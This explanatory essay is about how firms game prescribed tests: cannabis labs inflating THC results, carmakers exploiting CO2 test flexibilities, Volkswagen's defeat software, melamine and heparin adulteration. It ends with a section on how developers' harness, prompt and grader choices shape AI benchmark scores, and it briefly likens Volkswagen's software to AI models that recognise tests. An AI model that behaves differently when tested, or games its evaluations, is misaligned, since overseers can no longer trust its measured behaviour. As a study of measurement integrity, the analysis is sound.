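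The THC rules limit the error in the figure on the label to 10% in California and 15% in Colorado. So a company shopping for a laboratory wants a high result for THC and a low one for mould and pesticides.

### Signs of shopping in Washington and Nevada

Washington told cannabis laboratories to measure accurately but did not prescribe a method. Jikomes and Zoorob (2018) analysed the test results in the state's tracking system from June 2014 to May 2017 in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*. In *Author Correction* (2020), they removed duplicate entries, which left 215,285 results and did not change their conclusions.

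Among the six largest laboratories, the median THC result for high-THC flower ranged from 17.6% to 23.1%. A randomly chosen result from the highest-reading laboratory exceeded one from the lowest-reading laboratory 82% of the time. The gaps remained when the authors compared flower of the same strain from the same grower and adjusted for test date. The highest-reading laboratory also tended to report the highest levels of other compounds, so its procedure may simply have produced high readings for everything.

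The results of a second study are harder to explain that way. Some shops in Washington and Nevada wouldn't buy flower labelled below 20% THC, a threshold with no biological meaning. Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, compared the number of products just above 20% with the number just below, using about 143,000 results from Washington and 56,000 from Nevada.

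| Test results | Jump in number of products at 20% THC |
|---|---|
| Nevada, all laboratories | 43% |
| Washington, all laboratories | 17% |
| Washington, largest laboratory | 1% |
| Washington, two laboratories that the state had suspended | 47% |
| Growers who used both: their results from the largest laboratory | 2% |
| Growers who used both: their results from the suspended laboratories | 52% |

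A method that reads 3 points high moves every result up by 3 points, which leaves the distribution smooth. Growers can't create a step either, since nobody can tell 19.9% from 20.1% by looking at the plant. A step appears when somebody who has seen the result treats 19.8% differently from 20.2%, for instance by rounding up or running the test again. The same growers' results showed a step at the suspended laboratories but not at the largest one, so Zoorob concluded that the laboratories were probably responsible, though he cautioned that a statistical pattern can't prove misconduct.

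Neither study observed a grower switching laboratories, so the evidence for laboratory shopping is testimony. Zoorob quotes a laboratory executive whose clients said openly that they were choosing laboratories by their THC results. Josh Swider, co-founder of Infinite Chemical Analysis Labs in San Diego, said his laboratory lost nearly all its flower clients because it refused to inflate results, according to MJBizDaily's *Two-thirds of California marijuana labs can't test flower after rule change* (2024). But shopping had limits, at least in Washington, where the laboratory that reported the lowest THC was also the busiest, with a third of the flower results from the top six laboratories.

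### Innocent reasons for a wrong label

A wrong label doesn't prove that anyone cheated. University of Colorado Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted?* describes a 2025 study in which a secret shopper bought 277 products from 52 Colorado dispensaries, and chemists who hadn't seen the labels measured the THC. About 44% of the 178 flower products fell outside the 15% tolerance, compared with only four of the 99 concentrates (oils, waxes and similar extracts). The researchers pointed out that a plant, unlike oil, is not uniform, so two tests of the same batch of flower can disagree even when both are done honestly.

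Of the flower labels, 54 overstated THC and 23 understated it. Unevenness alone would make the two errors about equally common, and chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a thousand studies. Some of the excess of high labels could come from THC breaking down in storage. The average gap was only about 2 percentage points.

Two smaller Colorado studies had similar results. *Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) found an average of about 15% THC in 23 flower samples, well below what the labels claimed. *Commercial cannabis product testing* (2026) used 74 products donated by participants in an impairment study and found that labels overstated THC overall.

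Results can also vary within a single laboratory. Ripple, a Colorado manufacturer, sent disguised samples to six of the state's seven commercial laboratories over several weeks in late 2024. According to MJBizDaily's *Study* (2025), results for one flower sample ranged from 15.8% to 22.8% THC across laboratories, and results for another ranged from 17.9% to 22.8% at a single laboratory. Ripple has campaigned about unreliable testing and the study was small, but no client was asking the laboratories for a high number.

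Scatter like this makes repeat testing worthwhile. Suppose flower truly contains 19% THC and results vary around that with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single test reaches 20% about 31% of the time, while the best of three does so 67% of the time.

### Senate Bill 544 and the state procedure

Senate Bill 544, which California's governor signed in October 2021, required the Department of Cannabis Control to set a standard method for measuring THC and related compounds (cannabinoids) by the start of 2023. All licensed laboratories would have to use it. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2023) describes hundreds of comments on the first version and three further rounds of consultation. The early drafts also covered drinks, edibles, oils and creams, but after the second round the department narrowed the rule to dried flower and pre-rolls (ready-made joints) with nothing added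 to the flower. The rule took effect a year after the law's deadline.

The laboratory grinds the whole sample to pieces smaller than 1 mm, weighs 200 milligrams and mixes it with 40 millilitres of solvent. An instrument then pumps the liquid through a column, a packed tube that separates the compounds so a detector can measure each one. To convert the detector's signal into a concentration, the laboratory first runs solutions of known strength. The strongest required solution is 100 parts per million, and an extract of 20% flower contains about 1,000, so the analyst has to dilute it. A twentyfold dilution brings it to about 50.

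In answers to laboratories' questions, California Department of Cannabis Control's *Standard cannabinoid test method and operating procedures* sets out how much room they have:

| Fixed | Left to the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Sample weight of 200 mg | Detector wavelength, flow rate and injection volume |
| Seven calibration strengths, from 0.5 to 100 parts per million | Extra calibration strengths |
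| Cellulose powder as the blank material | Any column that separates neighbouring compounds well enough |
| Stems stay in the sample | Any grinder that reaches 1 mm |
| Undiluted extract measured before any dilution | Further dilutions, as needed |

The right-hand column is mostly performance criteria, so the state prescribed the steps that could shift a result but let laboratories keep much of their equipment. To show that it could run the method, a laboratory had to add known amounts of cannabinoids to blank material at two concentrations and measure each three times before testing flower for clients.

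The department estimated that a laboratory testing 100 samples a week would spend $23,118 a year on the method, or about $4.45 a sample. It estimated $84,110 for a laboratory that also had to buy a column, a grinder and a chromatography instrument. The itemised costs add up to that figure only if the $25,000 grinder is left out, so the first year could cost such a laboratory about $109,000.

Many California laboratories weren't cleared to test flower in early January 2024. MJBizDaily counted 12 of 37 that were, while Cannabis Business Times' *Only 18 of 38 Labs Compliant to Test California's Cannabis Flower* listed 18 as of 8 January. All twelve are on the longer list, so the department had probably cleared more between the two counts. Laboratories without clearance could still test edibles and concentrates, and the department said it knew of no significant delays.

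### What the laboratories objected to

Some laboratories thought the state's method was worse than their own. At a public hearing in August 2022, reported in Cannabis Business Times' *Cannabis Lab Managers Criticize DCC's Proposed Testing Regulations*, Travis Ruthenburg of SC Labs said that the method's 40 millilitres of solvent was more than a proper extraction needed and would create extra hazardous waste. A manager at Landau Labs said the method would slow small laboratories down. Swider had already paid for accreditation of a method that measured 19 cannabinoids, compared with nine for the state's.

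When products containing delta-8, a chemical relative of THC, reached the market, SC Labs quickly began testing for it. Its president, Josh Wurzer, said in MJBizDaily's *California rolls out plans to standardize cannabis testing statewide* (2021) that a mandatory reference method would stifle that kind of innovation.

The department conceded some of these points. It dropped the expensive very-low-temperature grinder and its liquid coolant but kept the 40 millilitres. Laboratories may add compounds to the standard method if they fully validate the addition, which answers the delta-8 example, but they may not replace the method with a better way of measuring THC in flower. That improvement has to wait for the state to revise its procedure, and such waits can be long; EPA kept the same mercury methods for 25 years.

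The most important objection was that the rule would not stop fraud. Evelyn Alvarez of Encore Labs said that dishonest laboratories inflated numbers intentionally, and that differences in method were not the cause. Scott Willard of Coverton Labs predicted that a standard method would do "absolutely nothing" about fraud, and listed ways to cheat without changing the method. He and Ruthenburg wanted the state to check products in shops.

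Nicole Elliott, the department's director, replied that the method would reduce variation between laboratories and that more measures would follow. She condemned deliberate inflation but didn't claim that a standard method alone would stop it. Her department had also argued that laboratories could find and correct problems more easily if they all used the same method.

The best argument for the rule is probably that laboratories can no longer blame a discrepancy on differences in method. A laboratory that reports 30% for flower the state measured at 22% has to blame the sample or admit a mistake.

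### THC labels after January 2024

Reported THC fell at first. Jackson, in *California THC levels drop as testing tightens*, cites figures from the analytics firm Headset, based on more than 90,000 samples from California shops. The median was 30.7% in December 2023 and 28.5% in March 2024. Zach Eisenberg of Anresco Laboratories doubted that the cannabis had changed, and said some laboratories had warned customers to expect lower numbers. Shops in March probably still had some flower tested under the old rules, so the full effect may have been larger. The rule also temporarily barred about half of the state's laboratories from testing flower, so part of the fall could reflect which laboratories remained.

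Swider and his laboratory director, Erik Paulson, then published, on the trade site Beard Bros Pharms, a comparison of labels with their own measurements. They used the state method throughout.

| Products | Samples | Average on label | Average measured | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower packaged and tested in late 2023 | 6 | 32.2% | 22.7% | 43% |
| Flower packaged and tested in 2024 | 34 | 30.4% | 22.1% | 39% |
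| Pre-rolls from 2024 | 7 | 25.6% | 15.8% | 64% |

The article concludes that the effect of the new method didn't last. This conclusion warrants caution because Infinite competes with the laboratories whose results it was checking. Someone else chose the 2024 flower samples it tested, and the article doesn't explain how, so suspicious products may be over-represented. If Infinite's measurements are too low, every label will look inflated.

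Most of these doubts do not overturn the finding that labels were still too high. All 47 labels were above the measured value, and only three of the 34 flower products from 2024 were within 10% of their label. Infinite's measurements would have to be about 27% too low for its error alone to explain the average gap. The way products were selected could explain more of the gap. The Colorado study, which used a shopper and blinded chemists, found an average gap of about 2 points, compared with 8 here.

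The comparison between years is much weaker. Infinite measured both sets, so a low bias there would largely cancel out, but the earlier set has only six samples. Their overstatements ranged from 28% to 61%, and those of the later flower from 7% to 95%. With that much scatter, the drop from 43% to 39% is compatible with anything from a true fall of about 16 points to a true rise of about 8, so these samples can't show that the method made no difference.

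Labeled THC fell by similar amounts in both sources, 1.8 points in Infinite's samples and 2.2 in Headset's. If California flower averages about 22% THC, as Infinite's measurements suggest, labels were almost 9 points too high in December 2023 and more than 6 too high in March, so the new rule closed roughly a quarter of the gap. California still seems to lack a study like Colorado's that could check this estimate or show how labels have changed since.

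### Cheating outside the method

Most of the gap might remain because many ways of raising a THC figure take place before the sample reaches the instrument or after the result leaves it, as Willard's list and the cases regulators have brought show.

| How the figure gets too high | What the single method does about it | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's old method honestly read high | Replaces that method | Comparison with other laboratories |
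| An analyst trims off the stems | Forbids it | Inspection |
| A sampler picks the best buds, or an analyst uses the potent powder at the bottom of the bag | Nothing | Video of sampling, or a retest of products in shops |
| The laboratory tests repeatedly and reports the highest result | Nothing | A record of every run |
| An analyst alters weights, calibration points or notes | Nothing | A retest of products in shops |
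| Somebody tests a different sample | Nothing | A retest of products in shops |

Regulators say they have found several of these. In July 2024 the department cancelled the licence of California Cannabis Testing Labs, alleging that it had retested samples to get falsely high THC results, according to MJBizDaily's *California regulators revoke marijuana testing lab license over fake results*. The department also accused the laboratory of faking test records for pesticides and mould toxins, and of adjusting equipment so that it couldn't detect some harmful chemicals, which would be a deliberate version of the insensitive mercury test. In Massachusetts, regulators suspended Assured Testing Laboratories in June 2025 for reporting favourable retests for yeast and mould, according to Talking Joints Memo's *Cannabis Control Commission Suspends License Of Independent Testing Laboratory*.

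California Cannabis Testing Labs, Certified Ag Labs and BelCosta Labs were among the first twelve laboratories that the state cleared to use its method. Certified Ag Labs later had its licence suspended, and BelCosta Labs' case went before a judge. The check before clearance showed that a laboratory could measure THC correctly in prepared samples, but not what it would do with a paying client's flower.

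### Proving that a laboratory inflated

The department told companies in September 2023 that it had begun testing products from shop shelves, but by early January 2024 the testing had led to no discipline. Enforcement then picked up, and MJBizDaily's *Fourth California marijuana testing lab loses license as crackdown continues* (2024) counted four laboratories that had lost their licences since December 2023. Not every case was mainly about THC. CRB Monitor reports that Verity Analytics' violations included breaking state environmental law.

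The case against BelCosta, one of California's busiest laboratories, shows that THC inflation is hard to prove even with an official method. According to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Notice of Provisional License Suspension* (2025), BelCosta reported 24.6% THC for one batch of flower, but the state laboratory measured 17.4% in product from the distributor and 14.7% in the sample that BelCosta had kept in reserve. The department also said that video showed BelCosta's staff failing to take representative samples at four companies.

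The state's two figures differ by 16%, more than the 10% it allows between a label and a test. BelCosta's figure was well above both, but the gap between the state's figures shows that the batch, its storage or the state's testing added a lot of variation.

In July 2026 an administrative law judge, Cindy Forman, found insufficient evidence that BelCosta had reported unreliable THC or mould results. MJBizDaily's *California cannabis regulators' fraud case against testing lab unravels* (2026) describes her findings about how the state handled its samples. An employee put them in a non-sterile plastic bag inside a backpack and drove them to a police station in the trunk of his car. They then spent 25 days in an evidence locker without temperature control. Heat and oxygen can change THC levels, and the handling could have introduced mould. The state did prove that BelCosta had committed lesser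 violations, such as sharing login details and failing to follow some of its own procedures.

The ruling shows only that the state couldn't prove BelCosta's 24.6% wrong, not that the figure was right. Forman ordered the department to restore the licence for a three-year probationary period, and the department had 100 days, until about the start of November, to adopt, change or reject her decision. The outcome may make little practical difference, because BelCosta has sold its equipment and its chief executive doesn't expect to reopen.

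The earlier condition on retesting assumed that every failed retest leads to a penalty. If only half of the cases hold up, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter the same company. If a case fails after the laboratory has closed, a business has been punished without being shown to be dishonest, and honest laboratories will notice.

Regulators have cheaper ways to decide where to look. California's laboratories upload their certificates to the state's tracking system, so the department could search for a jump in the number of results at 20% or 30% THC, as Zoorob did, or for laboratories whose results are far above the average, as Ruthenburg suggested. Neither search would prove anything, but both could help the department decide where to retest. Jikomes and Zoorob also recommended regularly sending the same disguised sample to every laboratory, which would measure honest differences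 between them. To detect favours for clients, the sample would have to look like a client's order.

California has chosen to test more cannabis products from shops. Angell's *California Governor Signs Bills On Marijuana Testing, Tracking And Consumer Access* (2026) reports that the governor signed Assembly Bill 1965 on 27 September 2026. Harris Sliwoski's *Three California Cannabis Bills We Tracked Became Law* (2026), from a law firm with cannabis clients, explains that retailers will have to let the department take products off their shelves for testing, and to show customers a product's test certificate on request. The firm expects these duties to begin in 2027. A competing bill, AB 1826, would have stopped minor errors in THC labels from automatically counting as misbranding, but it did not become law. The shelf tests will catch inflated results that the standard method missed, but the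 department will have to store its samples properly and test them quickly for the results to hold up at a hearing.

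## How companies optimise against a prescribed test

Most ways of inflating a THC figure in California lay outside the state's prescribed method, but European carmakers lowered their official carbon dioxide (CO2) figures while working within theirs. The rules allowed most of what they did. Since 2009 the European Union (EU) has limited the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding the limit, and many countries tax cars by the same official figure. Cutting a gram in the laboratory counts as much as cutting a gram on the road and can cost much less.

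### How a car gets its official CO2 figure

A car's official CO2 and fuel-use figures are method-defined quantities. Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until 2017, then began replacing it with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP).

Both procedures start on a test track with a coast-down test. A driver takes the car up to speed and puts it in neutral, and instruments record how long it takes to slow down. If a car of mass $m$ takes a time $\Delta t$ to slow from $v+\Delta v$ to $v-\Delta v$, the force holding it back at speed $v$ is about

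$$F(v) \approx \frac{2m\,\Delta v}{\Delta t}$$

Suppose a car weighing 1,400 kg takes 11 seconds to slow from 85 to 75 km/h. The force slowing it is about 353 newtons. If slicker tyres stretch the time to 12 seconds, the force falls to 324 newtons, or 8% less. Engineers repeat this at several speeds and fit a curve, $F = f_0 + f_1 v + f_2 v^2$, in which $f_0$ comes mostly from the tyres and $f_2$ mostly from the air. The three coefficients are the car's road load.

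The car then goes to a laboratory, where its driven wheels turn on rollers. A technician sets the rollers to resist with the force the road load predicts at each speed, so any error from the track carries over into the laboratory. A driver follows a line on a screen showing the required speed at each second. The NEDC trace lasted just under 20 minutes and averaged about 34 km/h, while the WLTP trace lasts 30 minutes and reaches 131 km/h. The laboratory collects the exhaust and divides the grams of CO2 by the distance. The carmaker then declares an official value.

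Every step of the NEDC left manufacturers some latitude. The UK Committee on Climate Change's *Vehicle emissions testing* describes part of it, and the Dutch research organisation TNO (2012) lists more. *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020) explains the trick of testing a car with a fully charged battery, so that the engine doesn't have to recharge it.

| Step | What the NEDC let a carmaker do |
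|---|---|
| Coast-down | Fit tyres with low rolling resistance, bake or shave them, adjust the wheel alignment, choose a favourable track |
| Preparing the car | Leave out heavy equipment such as the stereo, charge the battery fully |
| Setting the rollers | Use weight classes, so that a car near the top of its class ran at a setting lighter than its real weight |
| Driving the trace | Stay up to 2 km/h below the required speed, run the laboratory warm, keep the air conditioning off |
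| Declaring the result | Declare a value up to 4% below the measured one |

### What the latitude was worth

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Mock et al., 2017) compiles estimates of how much these choices contributed to the gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions. One study attributed more than a third of the gap to road loads, and another attributed more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. The two estimates may overlap, so subtracting both from the total could understate the contribution of other factors.

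Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'* describes a TNO study for the European Commission, which found that at least a third of the fall in official emissions, or 9 grams per kilometre (g/km), probably came from how carmakers handled the test. Later, TNO (2016) ran independent tests by the official NEDC procedure and got results 20 g/km above the official ones. This gap came from the roller tests alone and excludes the effects of an optimistic road load and test weight. It is large for two parties that both followed the rules, since the average new car in 2016 had an official figure of 118 g/km.

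The companies that ran the official tests had little reason to object. Carmakers paid them, much as cannabis growers pay their laboratories, and regulators neither checked nor published the road loads.

### The gap on the road

Most of the evidence on real driving comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. It compares official figures with fuel records, including those on Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log every tank of fuel. Burning a litre of petrol or diesel releases a nearly fixed amount of CO2, so CO2 emissions can be calculated directly from fuel records.

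Dornoff and colleagues estimated the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions at about 8% for cars from 2001 and 39% for those from 2017. Tietge and colleagues used 14 sources covering 1.1 million cars and found 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2016. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the newest ICCT study, gives 4% and about 37% for the same two years. The levels differ with the data and the method, but the gap grew by 31 to 33 percentage points in all three studies.

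As official figures fell, the same shortfall in grams became a larger percentage, which accounts for some of that growth. When Tietge and colleagues held the official figures at their 2001 level, the gap in the Spritmonitor data rose from 7% to 29% instead of 40%, so this effect explains about a third of the rise.

Other innocent causes explain some of the rest. More cars came with air conditioning, which was switched off during the test, and systems that stop the engine at traffic lights save more fuel in the laboratory than on most journeys. More aggressive driving seems an unlikely cause, because the website's users reported about the same mix of driving styles each year and the gap widened for careful drivers too.

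The timing of the gap's growth suggests that the test was a cause. The gap grew fastest between 2009 and 2015, as the EU's first mandatory limits took effect, and it jumped when a carmaker redesigned a model and so had it tested again. ICCT (2013) also noted a marked increase after 2007–2008, when several countries began to tax cars by CO2. It stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested that carmakers had broken the law.

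The WLTP gives carmakers much less latitude. It forbids charging the battery before the test, and a carmaker can no longer declare a value lower than the measured one. For cars registered in 2018, when both procedures were in use, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 30% under the NEDC and about 8% under the WLTP. An early estimate by Dornoff and colleagues put the WLTP gap at 14%, but it was based on 526 cars, and they called it preliminary.

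The switch gave carmakers a new incentive, this time to report high numbers. To convert its old target of 95 g/km into WLTP terms, the EU multiplied it by the ratio of each carmaker's declared WLTP values to its declared NEDC values in 2020. A ratio of 1.21 gives a target of 115 g/km. A carmaker that declared WLTP values 5% higher than necessary in 2020 would raise its target for 2021 to 2024 to almost 121 g/km. Dornoff and colleagues warned of this loophole but didn't show that anyone had used it. The EU narrowed it by simulating the NEDC values in software, physically testing a random 10% of newly approved vehicles, and basing the targets from 2025 on measured WLTP values.

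### Fuel meters against drivers' logs

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records all the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. Garages and inspectors read the data from it, or the car sends the data to its maker. Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 7.8 million cars and compared them with the drivers' logs. The table leaves out plug-in hybrids.

| Cars registered | Official test | Gap in German drivers' logs | Gap in EU fuel meters |
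|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% |

Most of the difference between the last two columns probably comes from who owns the cars. People who log their fuel mainly drive their own cars, while companies buy about 60% of new cars in Europe. Company drivers often don't pay for their own fuel and spend more time on motorways, and an earlier ICCT study put their gap about 8 points higher. If the gap is 12% for private cars and 20% for company cars, a fleet with 60% company cars averages about 17%. That accounts for five of the seven points between the two sources in 2023. The other two could come from comparing Germany with the whole EU, or from the habits of people who record every tank.

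A German who buys a car privately can therefore expect to use about 12% more fuel than the official figure, while 19% is the better number for the EU's emissions as a whole. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that the carmakers' association, ACEA, had objected to the ICCT's use of drivers' logs, calling them "not fully representative" and the fuel meters the only official source. The logs were unrepresentative, as ACEA said, but they understated the gap.

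The European Commission's first report on the fuel meters put the gap between real-world and official CO2 emissions for 2021 cars at 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The report covered only about a tenth of the cars registered that year. With readings from about 40% of them, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of just under 18% for both fuels. Early readings probably over-represent certain kinds of car. Díaz and colleagues' own small sample for 2023 gave a gap of 23%, which fell to 19% when they weighted the sample to match actual sales.

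In both sources, the gap grew slowly under the WLTP, by about 1.5 percentage points from 2021 to 2023, and it appears from the logs to have stopped growing in 2024. The Committee on Climate Change had expected it to widen to about 30% by 2025 as carmakers learned the new rules. For ordinary cars, the gap has so far been smaller than the committee expected.

The official figures are still a poor way to compare brands. For 2021–2023 cars, on-road emissions exceeded the official figure by an average of 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. A Toyota and a Renault with the same official figure of 120 g/km would emit about 131 and 151 g/km on the road if each had its brand's average gap.

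### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery is empty. Its official figure needs an assumption about how often people charge it. The test measures emissions $C_b$ while the car is using its battery charge and $C_e$ once the charge is gone, then combines them with a utility factor $U$, the assumed share of distance driven on battery charge:

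$$C = U\,C_b + (1-U)\,C_e$$

If a car emits nothing on battery and 150 g/km on its engine, a utility factor (the assumed share of distance driven on battery) of 84% gives an official figure of 24 g/km. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on battery, the car emits 105 g/km. The utility factor comes from a curve that depends on the car's electric range, so a bigger battery lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

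Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. The European Environment Agency published newer data in September 2026. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), which wants Europe to move to fully electric cars, calculated from them that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 g/km on the road and 24 in the test. T&E's release, *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, gives 169 g/km for combustion cars, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study by the Commission's research centre of cars registered from 2021 to 2023, shows a slightly larger advantage for plug-in hybrids, with 131 g/km for petrol plug-in hybrids and 166 for petrol cars.

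The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans to do so again for 2027. T&E's *Still smoking* reports that carmakers offset three-quarters of the resulting rise in official emissions on upgraded models by giving them a longer electric range. This benefits owners who charge, but those who don't get a heavier car with a better official figure. According to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), ACEA wants the 2027 correction cancelled, and a draft before the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

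### Mitsubishi's road loads

Unlike the carmakers that baked tyres, Mitsubishi Motors did not follow the prescribed method. Japan also sets its test rollers from a coast-down, and its rules prescribe how to do one. In April 2016 Mitsubishi admitted giving the government false road loads for four minicar models, about 625,000 cars, most of them built for Nissan. Nissan discovered the problem when its engineers measured the cars while working on the next generation and couldn't reproduce Mitsubishi's figures.

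Days later Mitsubishi disclosed that since 1991 it had measured road loads for the Japanese market with a "high-speed coasting test" instead of the prescribed one. The unapproved method may have had little effect on the result, since Mitsubishi said its own comparison in 2001 had found a difference of at most 2.3%. For the minicars, though, staff had also picked low readings instead of typical ones and had calculated some road loads without testing the car. When the government retested the minicars, their fuel economy was up to 16% worse than advertised.

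Another Japanese carmaker, Suzuki, admitted in May 2016 that it had calculated road loads from measurements of parts and wind-tunnel data instead of coasting whole cars, as the rules required. The government's retests found that its cars did at least as well as their official figures, so using the wrong method doesn't always flatter the result.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed what either company did, because the official testers set the rollers with the numbers the carmaker supplied. European testing had the same weakness.

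### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted low levels of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, in the official US test. Software in the cars monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During the test, the car runs on rollers, so nobody steers, and its speed follows a published schedule. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back, and the EPA said that NOx emissions then rose to as much as 40 times the US limit.

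Researchers at West Virginia University, hired by the ICCT, measured diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagens emitting between 5 and 35 times the NOx limit, while a BMW generally stayed within it. California's air regulator and EPA pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but further tests in 2015 still found high emissions. EPA then refused to approve the next year's models, and in September Volkswagen admitted to using software that reduced emissions during official tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

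This is the hardest of these cases to catch with an official test, because the testers followed the procedure and got a correct reading, but the car behaved differently afterwards. A later section covers a similar difficulty with AI models that recognise tests.

### Melamine and heparin

Chemical tests can have the same weakness when they measure a stand-in for what the limit covers. Protein tests based on nitrogen are an example. In the Kjeldahl method, the analyst boils the sample in sulphuric acid, which converts the nitrogen to ammonium, and measures the ammonium. For milk, the analyst multiplies the amount of nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein. The result includes any nitrogen that the acid releases, whether or not it came from protein.

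Melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by mass, so one gram of it reads as about 4.3 grams of protein. China required raw milk to contain at least 2.95% protein. Suppose a dealer adds a quarter of a litre of water to each litre of milk containing 3.2% protein. Protein falls to about 2.6%, and the milk fails. Adding just under a gram of melamine to each litre of the diluted milk brings the reading back to 2.95%.

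Sellers of wheat gluten had already used the trick, and pet food made with their gluten killed cats and dogs in North America in 2007. In 2008 Chinese doctors began finding kidney stones in babies, and investigators traced the stones to infant formula made from adulterated milk. By the official count, about 300,000 children fell ill and six died.

China published official methods for detecting melamine within weeks. In 2010 Codex adopted a limit of 1 mg/kg in powdered infant formula and 2.5 mg/kg in other foods. These tests detect melamine but not other nitrogen-rich chemicals. Chemists already had a more general method. They add an acid that makes the protein clump together, filter it out and measure only the nitrogen in the solid, while any melamine stays in the liquid. The United States had based payments to many dairy farmers on this "true protein" since 2000, but measuring total nitrogen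 is cheaper and remains in wide use.

The official test for heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, failed in much the same way. The United States Pharmacopeia's assay measured how well a sample kept sheep plasma from clotting. Around the start of 2008, dialysis patients in an American hospital had severe allergic-type reactions to the drug, and the FDA later received reports of dozens of deaths. Some batches contained large amounts of oversulphated chondroitin sulphate, a cheap chemical relative of heparin made from cartilage. This substance also slows clotting, so the adulterated batches had passed the assay. Identifying it required nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which reveals a molecule's structure, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move in an electric field.

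The pharmacopoeia added both techniques to its heparin standard in June 2008. In October 2009 it also replaced the clotting assay with one that measures how strongly the drug blocks the clotting enzyme thrombin, which the contaminant blocks only weakly under the test's conditions. The new assay was a clear improvement, but it also changed the size of the unit in which doctors prescribed heparin. The FDA warned them that heparin made to the new standard would be about 10% weaker per labelled unit.

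Of these fixes, a test for a named contaminant is the easiest to evade, since an adulterer can switch to another substance. An assay that responds only to the real ingredient is better, and NMR is useful alongside it because an unknown substance usually adds unexpected signals. None of these tests guarantees detection, because adulterers can also read the new standard and look for a cheap substitute that passes, but far fewer chemicals will.

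### Checking cars after the test

For cars, the remedies differ mainly in how much they take from the carmaker on trust.

| Check | Specially prepared test car | False road load | Software that detects the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the laboratory test with the carmaker's road load | Partly | No | No |
| Repeat the coast-down and laboratory test on a car from a dealer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure emissions on the road | Yes | Yes, roughly | Yes |
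| Read the fuel meters in customers' cars | Yes, on average | Yes, on average | Only if it affects fuel use |

Random checks have worked where the regulator repeated the coast-down. EPA audits found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 1.2 million cars, partly by using favourable coast-down results instead of the average of all of them (the effect of choosing the lowest result was described earlier). In 2014 the two companies agreed to a $100 million penalty. Europe moved towards such checks after the Volkswagen scandal. National authorities must now test some cars already on the market and check the CO2 values of cars in service, and since 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

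On-road tests are the best defence against software like Volkswagen's, though they are less precise than laboratory tests. Traffic, hills and temperature vary from one trip to the next, so a regulator has to allow a margin. When Europe introduced its on-road test for NOx in 2017, it let new diesel models emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, partly to give carmakers time to adapt. That margin could hide a lot of ordinary cheating, but not emissions 40 times the limit.

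The Committee on Climate Change reported an ICCT estimate that on-road tests combined with random checks could cut the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions to 8%. Europe has no on-road CO2 limit and is relying on fuel meters. According to the EEA's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*, the Commission must publish a method by 31 December 2026 for using real-world data to adjust each carmaker's average emissions from 2030, and say whether the adjustment is feasible. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to begin in 2027.

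An adjustment like this would remove most of the reward for optimising the test, since a gram saved only in the laboratory would be offset by a tighter target. It would also hold carmakers responsible for things they don't control, so a brand that sells mostly to companies would look worse than one that sells the same cars to private drivers. The ICCT's proposal partly avoids this by tightening a carmaker's target only when its gap grows, but then a brand that starts with a gap of 26% keeps most of its advantage over one that starts at 9%.

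## How harness, prompt and grader choices change AI test scores

Carmakers prepared the car and supplied the road load, but a published speed trace fixed most of the rest of the test. AI developers often control more of the test. When a company announces a benchmark score for a new model, its own staff may have written the prompt, chosen the harness, set the number of attempts and decided how to count runs that went wrong. Independent testers have to make the same choices.

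### From task set to reported figure

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. The tester gives the model a bug report and a copy of the code. The model only writes text, so a harness has to act for it. The harness sends the prompt, reads the reply, runs any command in it, adds the output to the conversation and asks the model for the next step. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness cuts or summarises it. The loop ends when the model submits a fix or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The grader then runs the software's own tests on the fix, and the score is the share of problems that pass.

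The tester has a choice at every stage:

| Stage | What the tester chooses |
|---|---|
| Task set | Which benchmark and version, all the tasks or a subset, internet access or none |
| Model settings | How much the model reasons before it answers |
| Prompt | The instructions, examples and required answer format |
| Harness | Tools, memory, handling of long conversations, retries, stopping limits |
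| Attempts | One or several per task, and how to pick among them |
| Grader | Software tests, another model or people |
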